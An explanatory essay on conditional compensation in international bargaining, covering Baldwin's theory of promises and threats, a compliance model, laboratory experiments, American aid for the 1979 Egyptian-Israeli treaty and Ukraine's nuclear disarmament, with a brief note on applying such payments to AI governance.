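# Conditional compensation as a means of securing compliance with international obligations and AI safety constraints

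## What conditional compensation is and how it is meant to work

Conditional compensation is money, goods, services or access that one party owes another only if the other accepts and keeps a stated obligation. A state can usually decline an international obligation it dislikes, and no court or police force will reliably make it keep one it has accepted. A government that badly wants another to close a plant or give up a weapon may therefore offer compensation. In December 1995, for instance, the G7 governments and the European Commission promised Ukraine grants and loans in return for closing the Chernobyl nuclear power station by 2000.

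The payer gives the compensation, and the recipient takes on the obligation. In game theory, a side payment is any transfer that one player makes to change another's choice. Conditional compensation is a side payment with terms that specify what the payer owes and what the recipient must do before it is due. The amount is often based on the recipient's incremental cost, the extra cost of meeting the obligation compared with carrying on as before. Verification means the inspections, measurements and records that the payer uses to check whether the recipient is meeting the obligation.

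Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence also use conditional compensation. The recipient would be a government on whose territory companies develop advanced AI, or a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. In exchange for something of value, the recipient would let outsiders test its models, accept limits on them, or stop a training run under stated conditions.

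### How it differs from aid, threats and sanctions relief

Under conditional compensation, the agreement names an act, and the donor pays only after the recipient performs it. A donor of ordinary aid may hope for goodwill, but the payment does not depend on any particular act by the recipient. A donor that writes conditions into an agreement but pays whether or not the recipient meets them is giving ordinary aid, whatever the agreement is called.

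A payment is harder to distinguish from a threat, because "I will pay you if you comply" seems to contain "I will not pay you if you don't". *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, a 1971 article by the political scientist David Baldwin, distinguishes them by the recipient's baseline, which is what the recipient expected to have when the other side began trying to influence it. A reward is an improvement on that baseline and a punishment is a loss from it. A man who expected a $200 bonus and gets $100 has not been rewarded. Likewise, refusing to pay a recipient who never expected the money is not a punishment. Baldwin called a commitment neither to reward nor to punish an "assurance". A payer can then promise money for compliance and assure the recipient that a refusal will leave its position unchanged.

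Sanctions relief gives back something the sanctioning government took away, while conditional compensation adds something the recipient would not otherwise have had. Baldwin took up an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which one man in a boat rocks it until the other agrees to row. The offer to stop rocking is attractive only because the rocking has already begun. The first man has used a punishment to lower the baseline, so that ending the punishment can serve as a reward. A government that offers to lift sanctions it imposed is in the same position. Many real packages contain both sanctions relief and compensation, and pricing them separately is useful because lifting an embargo may cost the payer nothing and even revive its own trade, while fuel or cash has to come out of somebody's budget.

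A recipient also comes to treat a yearly payment as its baseline, so withholding the payment in the fifth year will look much more like a punishment than it would have in the first. Psychologists have found that people tend to weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. If governments behave like people in this respect, which is uncertain, an established payment gives the payer more leverage than a new one of the same size, but withholding it also causes more resentment.

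Writers on international law sort rewards in two further ways, the first of which is by whether the reward comes from inside or outside the treaty. A reward inside the treaty is part of the treaty's own terms, such as the right to trade with other members or a fund that helps poorer members meet their obligations. A reward outside the treaty comes through a separate aid package or a linked agreement. For example, the European Union made the opening of membership talks with Croatia depend on the country's full cooperation with the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, although EU membership was unrelated to the tribunal's own rules. The talks were due to begin in March 2005 but began only in October, once the tribunal's prosecutors had confirmed that Croatia was cooperating.

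The other distinction is between rewards for joining a treaty and rewards for complying with it. A state's reasons for signing may no longer apply when it has to comply, and a payer that has already given the full reward for signing has nothing left to withhold. The European Union's GSP+ scheme combines the two. It removes import duties on most products from developing countries that respect a list of conventions on labour, human rights and corruption, and officials then monitor whether the countries apply them. Rewards inside a treaty tend to be more predictable, while those outside it tend to be easier to adjust if an obligation costs more than expected. Whether a reward is inside or outside a treaty depends a good deal on drafting, however, and the same grant for the same factory can be either, depending on which countries the treaty lists as eligible.

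### Promises cost money when they work

The most useful point in Baldwin's article is that a threat burdens its user mainly when it fails, whereas a promise burdens its user when it succeeds. A threat that works is never carried out, but a promise that works obliges the promiser to hand over the reward. If the other side refuses, the promiser loses nothing further. A bigger threat is more likely to succeed and so less likely to need carrying out, which means that someone confident of success can expect to lose little by making one. A bigger promise is also more likely to succeed, which makes the reward more likely to come due. Someone unsure of the odds will therefore tend to make threats bigger and promises smaller.

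It follows that promises suit cases where compliance is unlikely. Baldwin observed that a government enforces its criminal law with threats because most people will obey anyway, and punishing the few who disobey is far cheaper than rewarding everyone who obeys. He expected promises to be relatively more attractive between states, where a government is less likely to get its way. This contradicted the common opinion of the time, that positive inducements suited friendly domestic politics but were naive abroad.

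Offering payment can also meet political objections at home, even when it is the cheapest solution. Baldwin noted that when North Korea seized the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968, it was unthinkable for President Johnson to offer to buy it back, because fighting is considered honourable and paying one's way out of a fight is not. But he also thought that rewards make the recipient more willing to cooperate on other matters and in the future, while punishments leave what he called a scar. These are reasonable guesses, but Baldwin presented them as hypotheses, reached by deduction and by borrowing from psychology and sociology, and he offered no systematic evidence from politics.

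### A model of the bargain

A small model gives exact conditions for success. Suppose the obligation costs the recipient c each year, and the payer gives b for each year. A recipient that cheats saves c. Inspectors catch cheating with probability p and never accuse an honest recipient. Detection permanently ends the payments and brings a penalty F, which might be a fine, a sanction, a damaged reputation or zero. The recipient values a sum next year at δ times the same sum this year, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. A low δ can represent impatience, a government's expectation of losing office, or doubt that the arrangement will last. Without an agreement, the recipient gets zero.

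A recipient that joins and complies earns b − c a year, and one that refuses earns nothing. It will accept only if

b ≥ c.

The participation condition requires the payment to leave the recipient at least as well off as it would be if it refused the agreement. Negotiators who offer only to cover what an obligation will cost the other side meet this condition but no others.

The compliance condition is the stricter test. What the recipient expects to lose by cheating must be at least what cheating saves. Part of what it can lose is the future of the arrangement. Let V be the value of a stream of honest years, counted from its first year:

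V = (b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

Take payment in arrears first, which means payment after inspectors have checked the recipient's performance. An honest recipient gets b − c this year and a future worth δV. A cheat saves c. With probability 1 − p it escapes notice, collects b and keeps its future; with probability p it collects nothing, suffers F and loses the future too. Honesty is at least as good when

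b − c + δV ≥ (1 − p)(b + δV) − pF,

and this reduces to

p(b + F + δV) ≥ c.

With payment in advance, before the recipient performs, the cheat already has this year's money, and detection can no longer take it away. The b drops out of the bracket:

p(F + δV) ≥ c.

Suppose the obligation costs 100 a year, the only penalty is that the payments end, and δ is 0.9. The table gives the smallest payment that satisfies both conditions. Its last column covers an obligation that the recipient performs once, at a cost of 100, for a single payment made afterwards. No future payments are at stake in this case, so the compliance condition is pb ≥ c and the smallest payment is c/p.

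| Chance of catching a cheat | Yearly payment in arrears | Yearly payment in advance | Single payment in arrears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | 100 | 111 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 122 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 190 | 211 | 1,000 |

Covering the recipient's costs is enough only in the first row, and only if the payer pays afterwards. The required payment rises as inspection gets worse, and anything above 100 is profit for the recipient. The payer has to allow this profit because a recipient that only breaks even loses nothing when the arrangement ends. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the recipient must stand to lose 1,000, since a tenth of that equals the 100 it would save by cheating. A repeated arrangement can reach that total with a payment of 190 now and future profit worth 810, while a one-off deal has to offer the full 1,000 at once.

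A single payment in advance is the extreme case. The condition is then pF ≥ c, which does not depend on the size of the payment. Without a penalty, a calculating recipient has no reason to perform, however large the payment was.

The required payment also depends on δ and on the penalty. If δ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the yearly payment in arrears rises from 110 to 150 with even odds of detection, and from 190 to 550 with one-in-ten odds. A ruler who doubts that he will be in power next year has a low δ and so must be paid more. A credible penalty lowers the payment. With δ at 0.9 and even odds of detection, a penalty of 100 reduces the payment in arrears from 110 to 100. The payer saves 10 a year and never has to impose the penalty as long as the bargain holds.

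Verification is the quantity that the parties can most easily change by design, and it also depends on whether the incentive is a threat or a payment. A party under threat has every reason to hide what it is doing, whereas one that must prove compliance to be paid has some reason to allow inspection. Baldwin therefore expected threats to require more surveillance, but he rejected the stronger claim, made by two social psychologists, that a payer need not monitor at all because the recipient will volunteer proof. He pointed out that the recipient may be bad at gathering evidence or may forge it.

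The model treats the recipient as a single calculating actor, but the ministry that signs, the utility that loses its reactor and the workers who lose their jobs may be different parties, only some of whom receive the money. It also assumes that both sides know c, although the recipient usually knows it better and has a reason to overstate it.

### Why the payer may not pay

The payer, too, is tempted to cheat if it pays in arrears, because it already has what it wanted by the time payment is due.

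Suppose compliance is worth v a year to the payer. At the end of a year in which the recipient has performed, the payer can hand over b and keep the arrangement going, with a net gain of v − b in every later year. Or it can refuse, save b, and see the recipient stop. Paying is the better choice when

b ≤ δ(v − b)/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to b ≤ δv. The payer must value the obligation at somewhat more than it pays for it, and the margin grows as its own patience shrinks. (The formula gives both sides the same δ for simplicity. An elected government facing a hostile legislature may have a much lower one than the autocrat across the table.)

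Applied to the earlier numbers with δ at 0.9, this limit means that a payment of 110 in arrears is safe only if compliance is worth at least 122 to the payer, and a payment of 190 only if it is worth at least 211. The payer would have to hand over the same sums, 122 and 211, if it paid in advance. A payer that pays in advance has no unpaid bill to default on and will carry on as long as v is at least b, but it has to offer more to keep the recipient honest. Changing the date of payment moves the temptation to cheat from one side to the other, but when there is no outside penalty it does not widen the range of obligations worth buying.

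All of this assumes that the payer loses something by refusing to pay, which is not the case once the recipient has taken a step that can't easily be undone. After a country has shipped out a warhead or dismantled a reactor, the payer enjoys the benefit every year whether it pays or not. Refusing saves it b, and its only loss is any damage to its reputation with other countries. A recipient that foresees this will ask for the money first, but then the payer risks paying for a step that the recipient never takes. This problem can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides, even when both are sincere when they sign. *Side Payments in World Politics* (2025) therefore treats binding agreements as a requirement for credible side payments.

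Negotiators most commonly limit the risk of default by dividing the bargain into tranches, instalments that the payer releases as the recipient takes stated steps. If dismantling a plant costs 1,000 in ten equal steps, with an instalment after each, a recipient whose payer defaults loses 100 instead of 1,000. This limits the damage, but the payer still has a reason to default. After the tenth step the payer needs nothing more and has no reason to release the tenth instalment. A recipient that foresees this will not take the tenth step, which makes the ninth the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first step. In practice, parties do not usually reason all the way back, and most have other dealings with each other that a default would damage. But the last instalment still deserves special protection, and tranches do not work for acts that cannot be divided into steps, such as shutting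 down a reactor.

Escrow gives that protection when the payment is in money. A neutral third party holds the sum and releases it on proof of performance, so the payer no longer saves money by refusing to pay. Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, point out that escrow accounts and performance bonds are standard in real estate and construction. Escrow is more awkward between states, because both sides have to trust whoever certifies performance, and a parliament that votes money year by year may not want to hand over several years' payments in advance. Escrow also can't hold something that hasn't been built yet, such as a power station that will take a decade to finish.

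Where both sides have something to deliver, they can also exchange at the same moment, such as one shipment for another, so that neither has to deliver first and trust the other to follow. This suits goods that can be counted and loaded. It does little for a promise to refrain from something, because restraint can't be delivered at a single moment. The parties can only divide it into periods and pay for each, which brings back the yearly bargain and both of its temptations.

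### What happens when people can pay each other to cooperate

Economists have tested the basic idea in the laboratory using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, added a stage before the game in which each player could offer to pay the other for cooperating. The offers were binding, and both players saw them before choosing whether to cooperate.

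The table shows the payoffs without payments and after player 1 offers 5 and player 2 offers 4. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| Choices | Without payments | With payments of 5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 0, 11 | 4, 7 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 9, 0 | 4, 5 |
| Both defect | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |

In the original game, player 1 gains 3 by defecting against a cooperator (9 instead of 6), and player 2 gains 4 (11 instead of 7). These gains correspond to c in the model above. Player 1 must therefore offer player 2 at least 4, and player 2 must offer player 1 at least 3. Offers of exactly these amounts leave each player indifferent. If both offer one unit more, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, as the right-hand column shows.

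Charness and colleagues found that the rate of cooperation rose from 26 percent without payments to 50 percent with them. That is a large effect, but half of the choices were still defections, even though the experiment had removed most of what goes wrong outside a laboratory. Detection was certain, no payer could default, and everyone knew the sums. Andreoni and Varian called the support for the mechanism encouraging, and found some evidence that the subjects' tastes for cooperation and equity influenced their choices alongside the payments.

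In the follow-up by Charness and colleagues, players also cooperated more when they could offer payments, at rates of 43 to 68 percent compared with 11 to 18 percent when they could not. The experiment had nine sessions of sixteen people at the University of California at Santa Barbara, each with 25 rounds, and used three versions of the dilemma. These games were harder because the right payments made mutual cooperation stable without ruling out mutual defection, so each player still had to trust the other to recognize that cooperation was now in both their interests. Among offers large enough to work, cooperation was most common when the two payments were equal, and it was more common when the payments narrowed the gap between the players' final earnings than when they widened it. This suggests that a bargain worth accepting may still fail if one side thinks the split is unfair.

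States find it hard to make binding offers, and non-binding ones are less effective in the laboratory. In *Explicit versus Implicit Contracts for Dividing the Benefits of Cooperation*, Casari and Cason (2012) had pairs of people work on a joint project in which both had to exert effort and one of them, the strong partner, controlled the division of the proceeds. The rate at which both worked hard doubled when the strong partner could promise an unenforceable bonus, and more than tripled when the strong partner could commit to an enforceable contract. Strong partners without a contract most often promised an equal split, but delivered one only about a quarter of the time. As people gained experience, effort declined under the unenforceable promise and rose under the contract. The participants were individuals with no voters or ministries behind them, so the figures do not carry over to governments.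 The pattern is still what one would expect from the payer's side of the model, since an unenforceable promise helps only until the other party learns how unreliable it is.

### Perverse incentives, low additionality and renegotiation

A bargain that meets all the conditions so far can still be a bad use of money. One danger is that the payment can create a perverse incentive, a reason to produce or threaten more of the harm. Baldwin called this problem blackmail. If a man is known for buying off his opponents, others have a reason to become his opponents. Baldwin mentioned the suggestion, perhaps made in jest, that poor countries had an interest in keeping a Communist threat alive at home to qualify for American aid. The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever a payment depends on a reduction from some starting level, because the recipient can raise that level first. A payer can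 guard against this by using the level from a date before anyone knew that money was coming, if records from that date exist.

A second danger is that the recipient would have complied anyway. Additionality is the share of paid-for compliance that would not have happened without the payment. Suppose a payer gives 110 to each of ten recipients and all ten comply, but six would have done so regardless. The payer has spent 1,100 for the compliance of four, or 275 each, and cannot tell this from the inspection reports, since all ten passed. Self-selection makes the problem worse, because the recipients for whom an obligation costs least are the first to sign up. Payments differ most sharply from threats in this respect, since threatening people who would have behaved well anyway costs almost nothing, while paying them can use up the whole budget.

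Either side may also demand to renegotiate, because the model sets only a range for the payment. If compliance is worth 200 to the payer, δ is 0.9 and cheating has a 50% chance of being caught, any yearly payment in arrears between 110 and 180 can give the recipient reason to comply and the payer reason to pay. A recipient that agreed to 110 may later ask for 150, and the payer would still rather pay than lose the arrangement. Equally, a payer that agreed to 150 may try to cut the payment to 110. Paying in tranches can make this problem worse when the early steps are worth little without the final one. A payer that has funded nine tenths of a project, and will get no benefit until the rest is complete, is in a weak position to refuse a higher price for the last tenth.

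## American arms, loans and airbases for the Egyptian-Israeli peace of 1979

Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in the 1967 war. In September 1978 President Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Menachem Begin of Israel met President Jimmy Carter at Camp David and agreed on the outline of a peace. Sadat and Begin signed the peace treaty in Washington on 26 March 1979. Israel agreed to withdraw all its forces and civilians from Sinai within three years. Egypt agreed to recognise Israel, let Israeli ships through the Suez Canal and keep the Egyptian army in Sinai within fixed limits. The United States paid both countries, although it was not a party to the treaty and their obligations were to each other.

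### What Washington promised

Carter made the first offer, on airbases, at Camp David. He said the United States would help Israel replace Eitam and Etzion, its two air force bases in Sinai, if Congress approved the money. Harold Brown, his Secretary of Defense, worked out the cost later that year. According to *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter*, the two bases held four squadrons, or 120 planes, but Israel wanted room for five squadrons, which would require three new bases in the Negev desert at about $1.5 billion. To limit the payment to Israel's incremental cost, Brown advised Carter to pay for four squadrons at two sites, at $1.045 billion, and leave any expansion to Israel.

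In March 1979, a second *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter* described the arms offers Brown had made to the defence ministers, Kamal Hassan Ali of Egypt and Ezer Weizman of Israel. Once there was a treaty, and if Congress approved, Egypt could expect $1.0 to $1.5 billion over three years and Israel $2.0 to $2.5 billion. Brown's price list for Egypt included twelve batteries of Hawk anti-aircraft missiles for $500 million, fifty F-5 fighters for $500 million and a thousand armoured personnel carriers for $125 million. The list came to about $2.1 billion, more than the aid on offer, so the Egyptians would have to choose. Brown had refused Egypt F-15 and F-16 fighters, attack helicopters and M60 tanks.

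About a week before the signing, Brown and Weizman settled on $3 billion for Israel. Of this, $800 million would be a grant and the rest credits, according to Quandt (1979), in *Memorandum From William B. Quandt of the National Security Council Staff*. The arms sales Brown approved included 600 air-to-air missiles, 200 tanks and 200 howitzers. Egypt would get credits for only half of its $1.5 billion and have to find the other half in cash, presumably from Saudi Arabia. On the day Brown was due to sign the offer, Brzezinski, the national security adviser, objected that it was "extremely lopsided in Israel's favor" (Brzezinski, 1979, *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*), and Carter agreed to offer Egypt credits for the full amount. The extra $750 million of credit added only $75 million to the budget, because Congress had to set aside just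 a tenth of a loan's value as a guarantee.

The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Egypt* reproduces Brown's letter to Ali of 23 March. In it, Brown offered equipment and services worth $1.5 billion over three years, with up to $500 million a year in credits at current interest rates. Egypt would repay the principal over twenty years, after a ten-year grace period. An attached list sorted the equipment by how firm the offer was. The United States was "prepared to approve" ten C-130 transport planes, sixteen heavy helicopters, twelve Hawk batteries, 800 armoured personnel carriers and four old destroyers. It would "consider favorably" F-4 Phantom fighters, diesel submarines and patrol boats, subject to further discussion.

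On 2 April, Carter (1979) presented the whole $4.8 billion package to Congress in *Letter to Six Congressional Committee Chairmen on the Egyptian-Israeli Peace Treaty*. The package included $300 million in economic loans for Egypt and was in addition to the regular aid both countries already received.

| Item | Amount ($ million) | Form | Stated purpose | Charge on the budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
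| Israel, airbases | 800 | Grant | Replacing Eitam and Etzion | 800 |
| Israel, military credits | 2,200 | Guaranteed loans | Other relocation costs, upgrading forces | 220 |
| Egypt, military credits | 1,500 | Guaranteed loans | Modern equipment | 150 |
| Egypt, economic aid | 300 | Loans | Development | 300 |
| Total | 4,800 | | | 1,470 |

Only the airbase grant paid for a particular act. It replaced two named bases that Israel had to evacuate, and it came as construction work, which Israel could not easily divert to other uses. Egypt's credits were tied much more loosely to its obligations. Congress justified the credits by citing Egypt's "shift from reliance on Soviet weaponry", which had begun years earlier and was not required by the treaty.

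The loans were also worth far less to the recipients than their face value, because they had to be repaid with interest at prevailing rates. Congress doubted that they would be repaid on those terms, noting in the authorising law that both countries already had an "enormous external debt burden" and that it might have to ease them later.

### From letters to money

All of these promises depended on Congress. Brown's letter committed Carter only to recommend the money. An agreement that the United States signed with Israel on the day of the treaty was vaguer. According to the text in Jewish Virtual Library's *Memorandum of Agreement* (1979), the United States would "endeavor to be responsive" to Israel's military and economic needs, if Congress authorised and appropriated the funds. Some members disliked the idea. JTA's *White House Seeks to Allay Fear* quotes Senator William Proxmire, who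 called it "a remarkable contradiction" to negotiate a peace and then need $5 billion of arms exports "to button up that treaty".

Congress nevertheless passed the authorising law within four months. The *Special International Security Assistance Act of 1979* (Public Law 96-35, 1979) took effect on 20 July and matched every item in Carter's request. It authorised $800 million for the bases, $370 million to guarantee $3.7 billion of military loans, and $300 million in economic support for Egypt. It did not approve any particular weapons sale, which still had to go through the normal review, or endorse any other undertaking that Carter's officials might have given. Congress described the military loans as part of a "one time extraordinary assistance package".

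An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. The funds did arrive, and by October 1979 officials had committed all of Egypt's $1.5 billion to specific purchases. In December the White House described Israel's grant and credits as available for disbursement over about three years. It also announced that Carter would ask for another $200 million in credits for Israel because of inflation and the country's balance of payments (Carter, *Foreign Military Sales Credits for Israel White House Statement*).

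### Who could have defaulted, and when

The treaty came into force on 25 April 1979, when Egypt and Israel exchanged ratifications. For almost three months, they were bound by it while the United States was not yet bound to provide the aid. They had no right to wait for the money, because in Article VI each undertook to perform its obligations "independently of any instrument external to this Treaty" (MFO, *The Egyptian-Israeli Peace Treaty*). If Congress had rejected the aid package, Israel would still have had to return all of Sinai to Egypt.

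Israel had to give up land first. It had nine months to withdraw behind a line from El Arish on the Mediterranean to Ras Muhammad at the southern tip of the peninsula, which returned roughly two-thirds of Sinai. Egypt did not have to establish normal relations until Israel had finished this withdrawal. Egypt could then have kept the land and refused an ambassador, but that would have put at risk the return of the remaining third, which Israel still held. The United States meanwhile hurried its first arms deliveries to Egypt. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown and Secretary of State Vance*, Brown and Vance told Carter that the first F-4s would arrive before 6 October, the anniversary of the 1973 war, because the date mattered to Sadat.

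From January 1980 the bargain depended on the bases. Israel had to leave Eitam and Etzion by April 1982, and if the replacement bases were not ready, it would have to give up capacity or break the treaty. Brown had judged that Israel could not build them in three years by itself, so the Pentagon managed the work. The $800 million did not cover the estimated cost, and the law required Israel to supply the difference in advance. General John Morris of the Army Corps of Engineers later explained that this rule was useful because Israel was paying the last part of the bill and so kept any savings up to that amount.

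Construction of the bases fell behind schedule. JTA's *Israel Air Force Taking Over New Negev Air Bases* reports that the first squadron flew into the Ovda base while it was still "far from completion", and that officials feared work would continue past the final withdrawal. Israel still left Sinai on the agreed date, except for Taba, a small disputed enclave on the Gulf of Aqaba that it handed over in 1989 after international arbitration. The delay did no lasting harm, perhaps because planes could already fly from the unfinished base.

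That withdrawal was nearly irreversible, since Israel could have undone it only by going to war. Egypt now had almost all of its land back, and the United States had committed all of its credits, but Egypt's duty to keep its forces in Sinai small had no end date. The package Congress approved in 1979 left the United States with little to withhold if Egypt stopped observing the limits.

### Verification in Sinai

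The treaty divides the area into four zones. Egypt may keep one mechanised infantry division in Zone A, along the Suez Canal, with up to 22,000 personnel, 230 tanks and 126 artillery pieces. In the middle zone, Zone B, it may keep four border battalions with light weapons and wheeled vehicles, totalling up to 4,000 people. Only Egyptian civil police and international forces may operate in Zone C, next to the border. Israel may keep four infantry battalions in Zone D, a strip on its side of the border, totalling up to 4,000 people, but no tanks or artillery. Neither side may station combat aircraft or build military airfields in any of the zones. The two governments can change these arrangements by agreement, so an Egyptian force above the limit is not a breach if Israel has consented to it.

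These obligations are well suited to verification because inspectors can count tanks and battalions in open desert, and neither country has a large civilian industry in Sinai to hide them in. The treaty calls for inspections at least twice a month and within 48 hours of a request from either side. The inspectors report to both parties.

The United States already had a civilian operation in the Sinai, the Sinai Field Mission, which it had set up in 1976 to watch two mountain passes after an earlier disengagement agreement. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the mission's work in *U.S. Role in Sinai Important to Mideast Peace* (1981). Between 1976 and January 1980 the mission monitored about 240 square miles with electronic sensors and manned posts. It reported 90 violations, most of them minor and quickly corrected. It then switched to inspecting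 force levels across more than 15,600 square miles, with three leased helicopters and a smaller staff. The mission cost about $103 million from 1976 to 1982, much less than the payments.

The treaty assigned permanent monitoring to the United Nations, but Carter had guaranteed in separate letters to both parties that the United States would arrange an alternative force if the United Nations could not provide one. In May 1981, with a Soviet veto expected, the Security Council failed to agree on a force. The United States, Egypt and Israel then created the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), an independent organisation of about 2,500 people, over 1,200 of them supplied by the United States. The United States paid 60 percent of the start-up costs, and from 1983 the three governments were to share the running costs equally. Egypt and Israel, the recipients of American aid, therefore help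 to pay for their own inspection. The inspectors do not control that aid, and a finding of a violation does not stop a payment.

### How much the payment explains

Some participants thought that the aid mattered a great deal. General Ernest Graves, who ran the Pentagon's security assistance programme, helped to cost the Israeli requests. In *Engineer Memoirs*, an interview in the Army Corps of Engineers' oral history series, he said that the offer to both countries was "a major inducement in the Camp David process". Carter warned Congress that delay could upset the timing of the withdrawal. Both men had reasons to stress the importance of a programme they were responsible for, though Graves was speaking after the event, when he no longer had to win support for it.

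Weizman gave the best evidence on the other side. On 16 March 1979, ten days before the signing, he asked Secretary of State Cyrus Vance for another $1 billion for redeployment and $500 million a year in extra regular aid, so that he could tell the Israeli parliament that "our defense problems are being taken care of". The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Israel* records him saying that Israel would still sign without the money, but "there will be much less joy". He admitted this even though a negotiator who wants money has every reason to hint that the deal will fail without it. Israel signed after getting about half of the extra billion and no increase in the yearly aid.

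His remark was about the increase, not the whole package. By then Israel could count on at least $2 billion, including help with the bases. It is quite possible that the first billion was decisive and a fourth was not. The bases are the part most likely to have been decisive, since without them the Israeli air force would have had to crowd its squadrons into fewer airfields or stay longer in Sinai.

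The American money seems too small to explain why Egypt signed. Officials believed that Egypt had been receiving about $800 million a year in military aid from Arab states, which withdrew their support over the treaty. The American credits that replaced this aid came to $500 million a year, and Egypt had to repay them. On money alone, the bargain would have failed the participation condition, because Egypt was worse off than if it had refused. The treaty attracted Sadat because it returned Sinai without another war. He may not have expected to lose the Arab money, since the Americans had assumed that it would continue when they proposed the package. Israel gained a quiet southern border and passage through the Suez Canal.

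Both states therefore had strong reasons to make peace even without American aid. The aid probably helped more with the three-year timetable and the domestic politics of each country than with the decision to sign. A later suspension offers a partial test of whether Egypt's compliance depended on aid. In October 2013, after the Egyptian army had overthrown President Mohamed Morsi, the Obama administration held back fighters, helicopters and other equipment. It did not release all of them until March 2015, and Egypt kept observing the treaty. But the suspension was partial and Egypt could expect it to end, so it is weak evidence of what a permanent cut-off would do.

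### How a one-time package became permanent

The package began to grow almost as soon as Congress had called it a one-off. In mid-1979 Brown and Vance proposed regular military credits for Egypt "outside the peace package", at about $500 million a year from fiscal year 1982. They foresaw the objection that Congress had already paid for those years, but thought it manageable. By September the recommendation was $800 million a year for five years, plus $350 million in 1981, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Policy Review Committee Meeting*. Brown argued that Sadat had "burned his bridges" by turning to Washington and that the Arab money was gone. The committee also backed the sale of F-16s and M60 tanks, both of which Brown had refused Egypt six months earlier.

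Part of the pressure came from the first package's delivery schedule. Officials had placed Egypt's deliveries early in the three years, which helped Sadat but would leave a gap of two or three years before anything new arrived. Vance and the deputy defence secretary proposed closing the gap with "cash-flow financing" in a memorandum that Brzezinski forwarded to Carter that autumn. Ordinarily, the government sets aside the full price of a weapon before ordering it. With cash-flow financing, it sets aside only what falls due that year and counts on Congress to provide the rest later. Eighty F-16s cost $1.8 billion, more than any single year's credits, so this method let Egypt order them sooner.

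The same memorandum ruled out any formal commitment for more than a year at a time. But Congress can't easily refuse future money once a country has signed contracts that depend on it. GAO said a few years later that large orders under Israel's programme implied a commitment to approve large sums in future. Successive administrations used cash-flow financing for Egypt from 1979. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Ending Cash Flow Financing to Egypt*, the White House announced in 2015 that it would end the practice in fiscal year 2018.

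Carter did not sign the recommendations of autumn 1979, but Egypt still received the aid. GAO's *Forging a New Defense Relationship With Egypt* (February 1982) put Egypt's credits for fiscal year 1982 at $900 million, making it the second-largest recipient of American military aid. The aid reached $1.3 billion a year in 1987 and was still at that level almost three decades later (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

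This gave the United States something to withhold after 1982, which the original package had not done. There is little sign that anyone planned it that way. Officials justified the new aid by citing the lost Arab money, the delivery gap and Sadat's value as an ally, and hardly mentioned the force limits in Sinai. But once a recipient relies on a payment, its effect on the compliance condition is the same whatever the motive.

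### Whether the aid depends on the treaty

Neither Brown's letter nor the 1979 law provided for stopping the money if Egypt or Israel broke the treaty. In the separate agreement with Israel, the United States promised to take "remedial measures" against violations, possibly including economic ones, but it reserved the choice of measures. Congress explicitly linked aid to compliance only from fiscal year 2012, when its yearly appropriations acts made military aid to Egypt depend on the Secretary of State certifying that Egypt was meeting its obligations under the treaty. This condition is part of American law, so Congress can drop it in any year, and Egypt has no treaty right to the money even if it complies.

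In September 2025 Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked the Trump administration to press Egypt over its military build-up in Sinai, according to World Israel News' *Sisi insists Egypt wants peace, while Netanyahu fears military buildup means war* (2026), which relays earlier reporting by Axios. Israeli officials said that Egypt had lengthened runways so that fighter jets could use them and had dug underground facilities that might hold missiles, though they had no evidence that any did. Egypt replied that its deployments were defensive and protected its borders.

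The accusation is harder to settle than one about the number of tanks, because a longer runway does not show that fighters are based there and a tunnel can store many things. However, the treaty restricts military installations as well as forces. An Israeli official also complained that the MFO had reduced its surveillance flights, which made Egyptian activity harder to check. The dispute was still open on 15 October 2026, when President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi said that Egypt would never pose a threat to Israel.

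The United States has continued to pay Egypt. On 1 October 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio waived the human rights conditions on $320 million of Egypt's $1.3 billion in aid (Ayoub, 2026, *October 7 taught Israel a brutal lesson; Egypt is the next test*). He cited national security and Egypt's help in the conflict with Iran.

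## Reactor fuel and dismantling aid for Ukraine's nuclear warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine was left with more nuclear weapons than any country except Russia and the United States. By June 1996 it had sent all the warheads to Russia. In return it received fuel for its nuclear power stations, relief from some of its gas debts, American help with dismantling missiles and bombers, and a written assurance that Russia, the United States and Britain would respect its borders. Russia and Ukraine successfully exchanged fuel for warheads in matched batches. The assurance was not divided into stages in this way, and Russia broke it in 2014.

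### What Ukraine held and what it asked for

Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles, which could carry 1,240 warheads to the United States, and 44 long-range bombers with nuclear cruise missiles. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) lists about 1,900 of these strategic warheads and about 2,500 tactical ones for shorter-range weapons. Steven Pifer helped negotiate the agreement as an American diplomat, so he knew the events firsthand but also had a stake in defending the result.

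Ukraine had custody of the weapons but could not fire the missiles alone. Both governments said that a launch needed orders from Moscow and from the Ukrainian president. Ukrainian troops manned the launch posts and guarded the bunkers that held spare warheads and the bombers' weapons. American officials learned this only in autumn 1993, through a casual remark. Russian officers trusted the guards, who were former colleagues, but had still removed the firing devices from the warheads in the bunkers.

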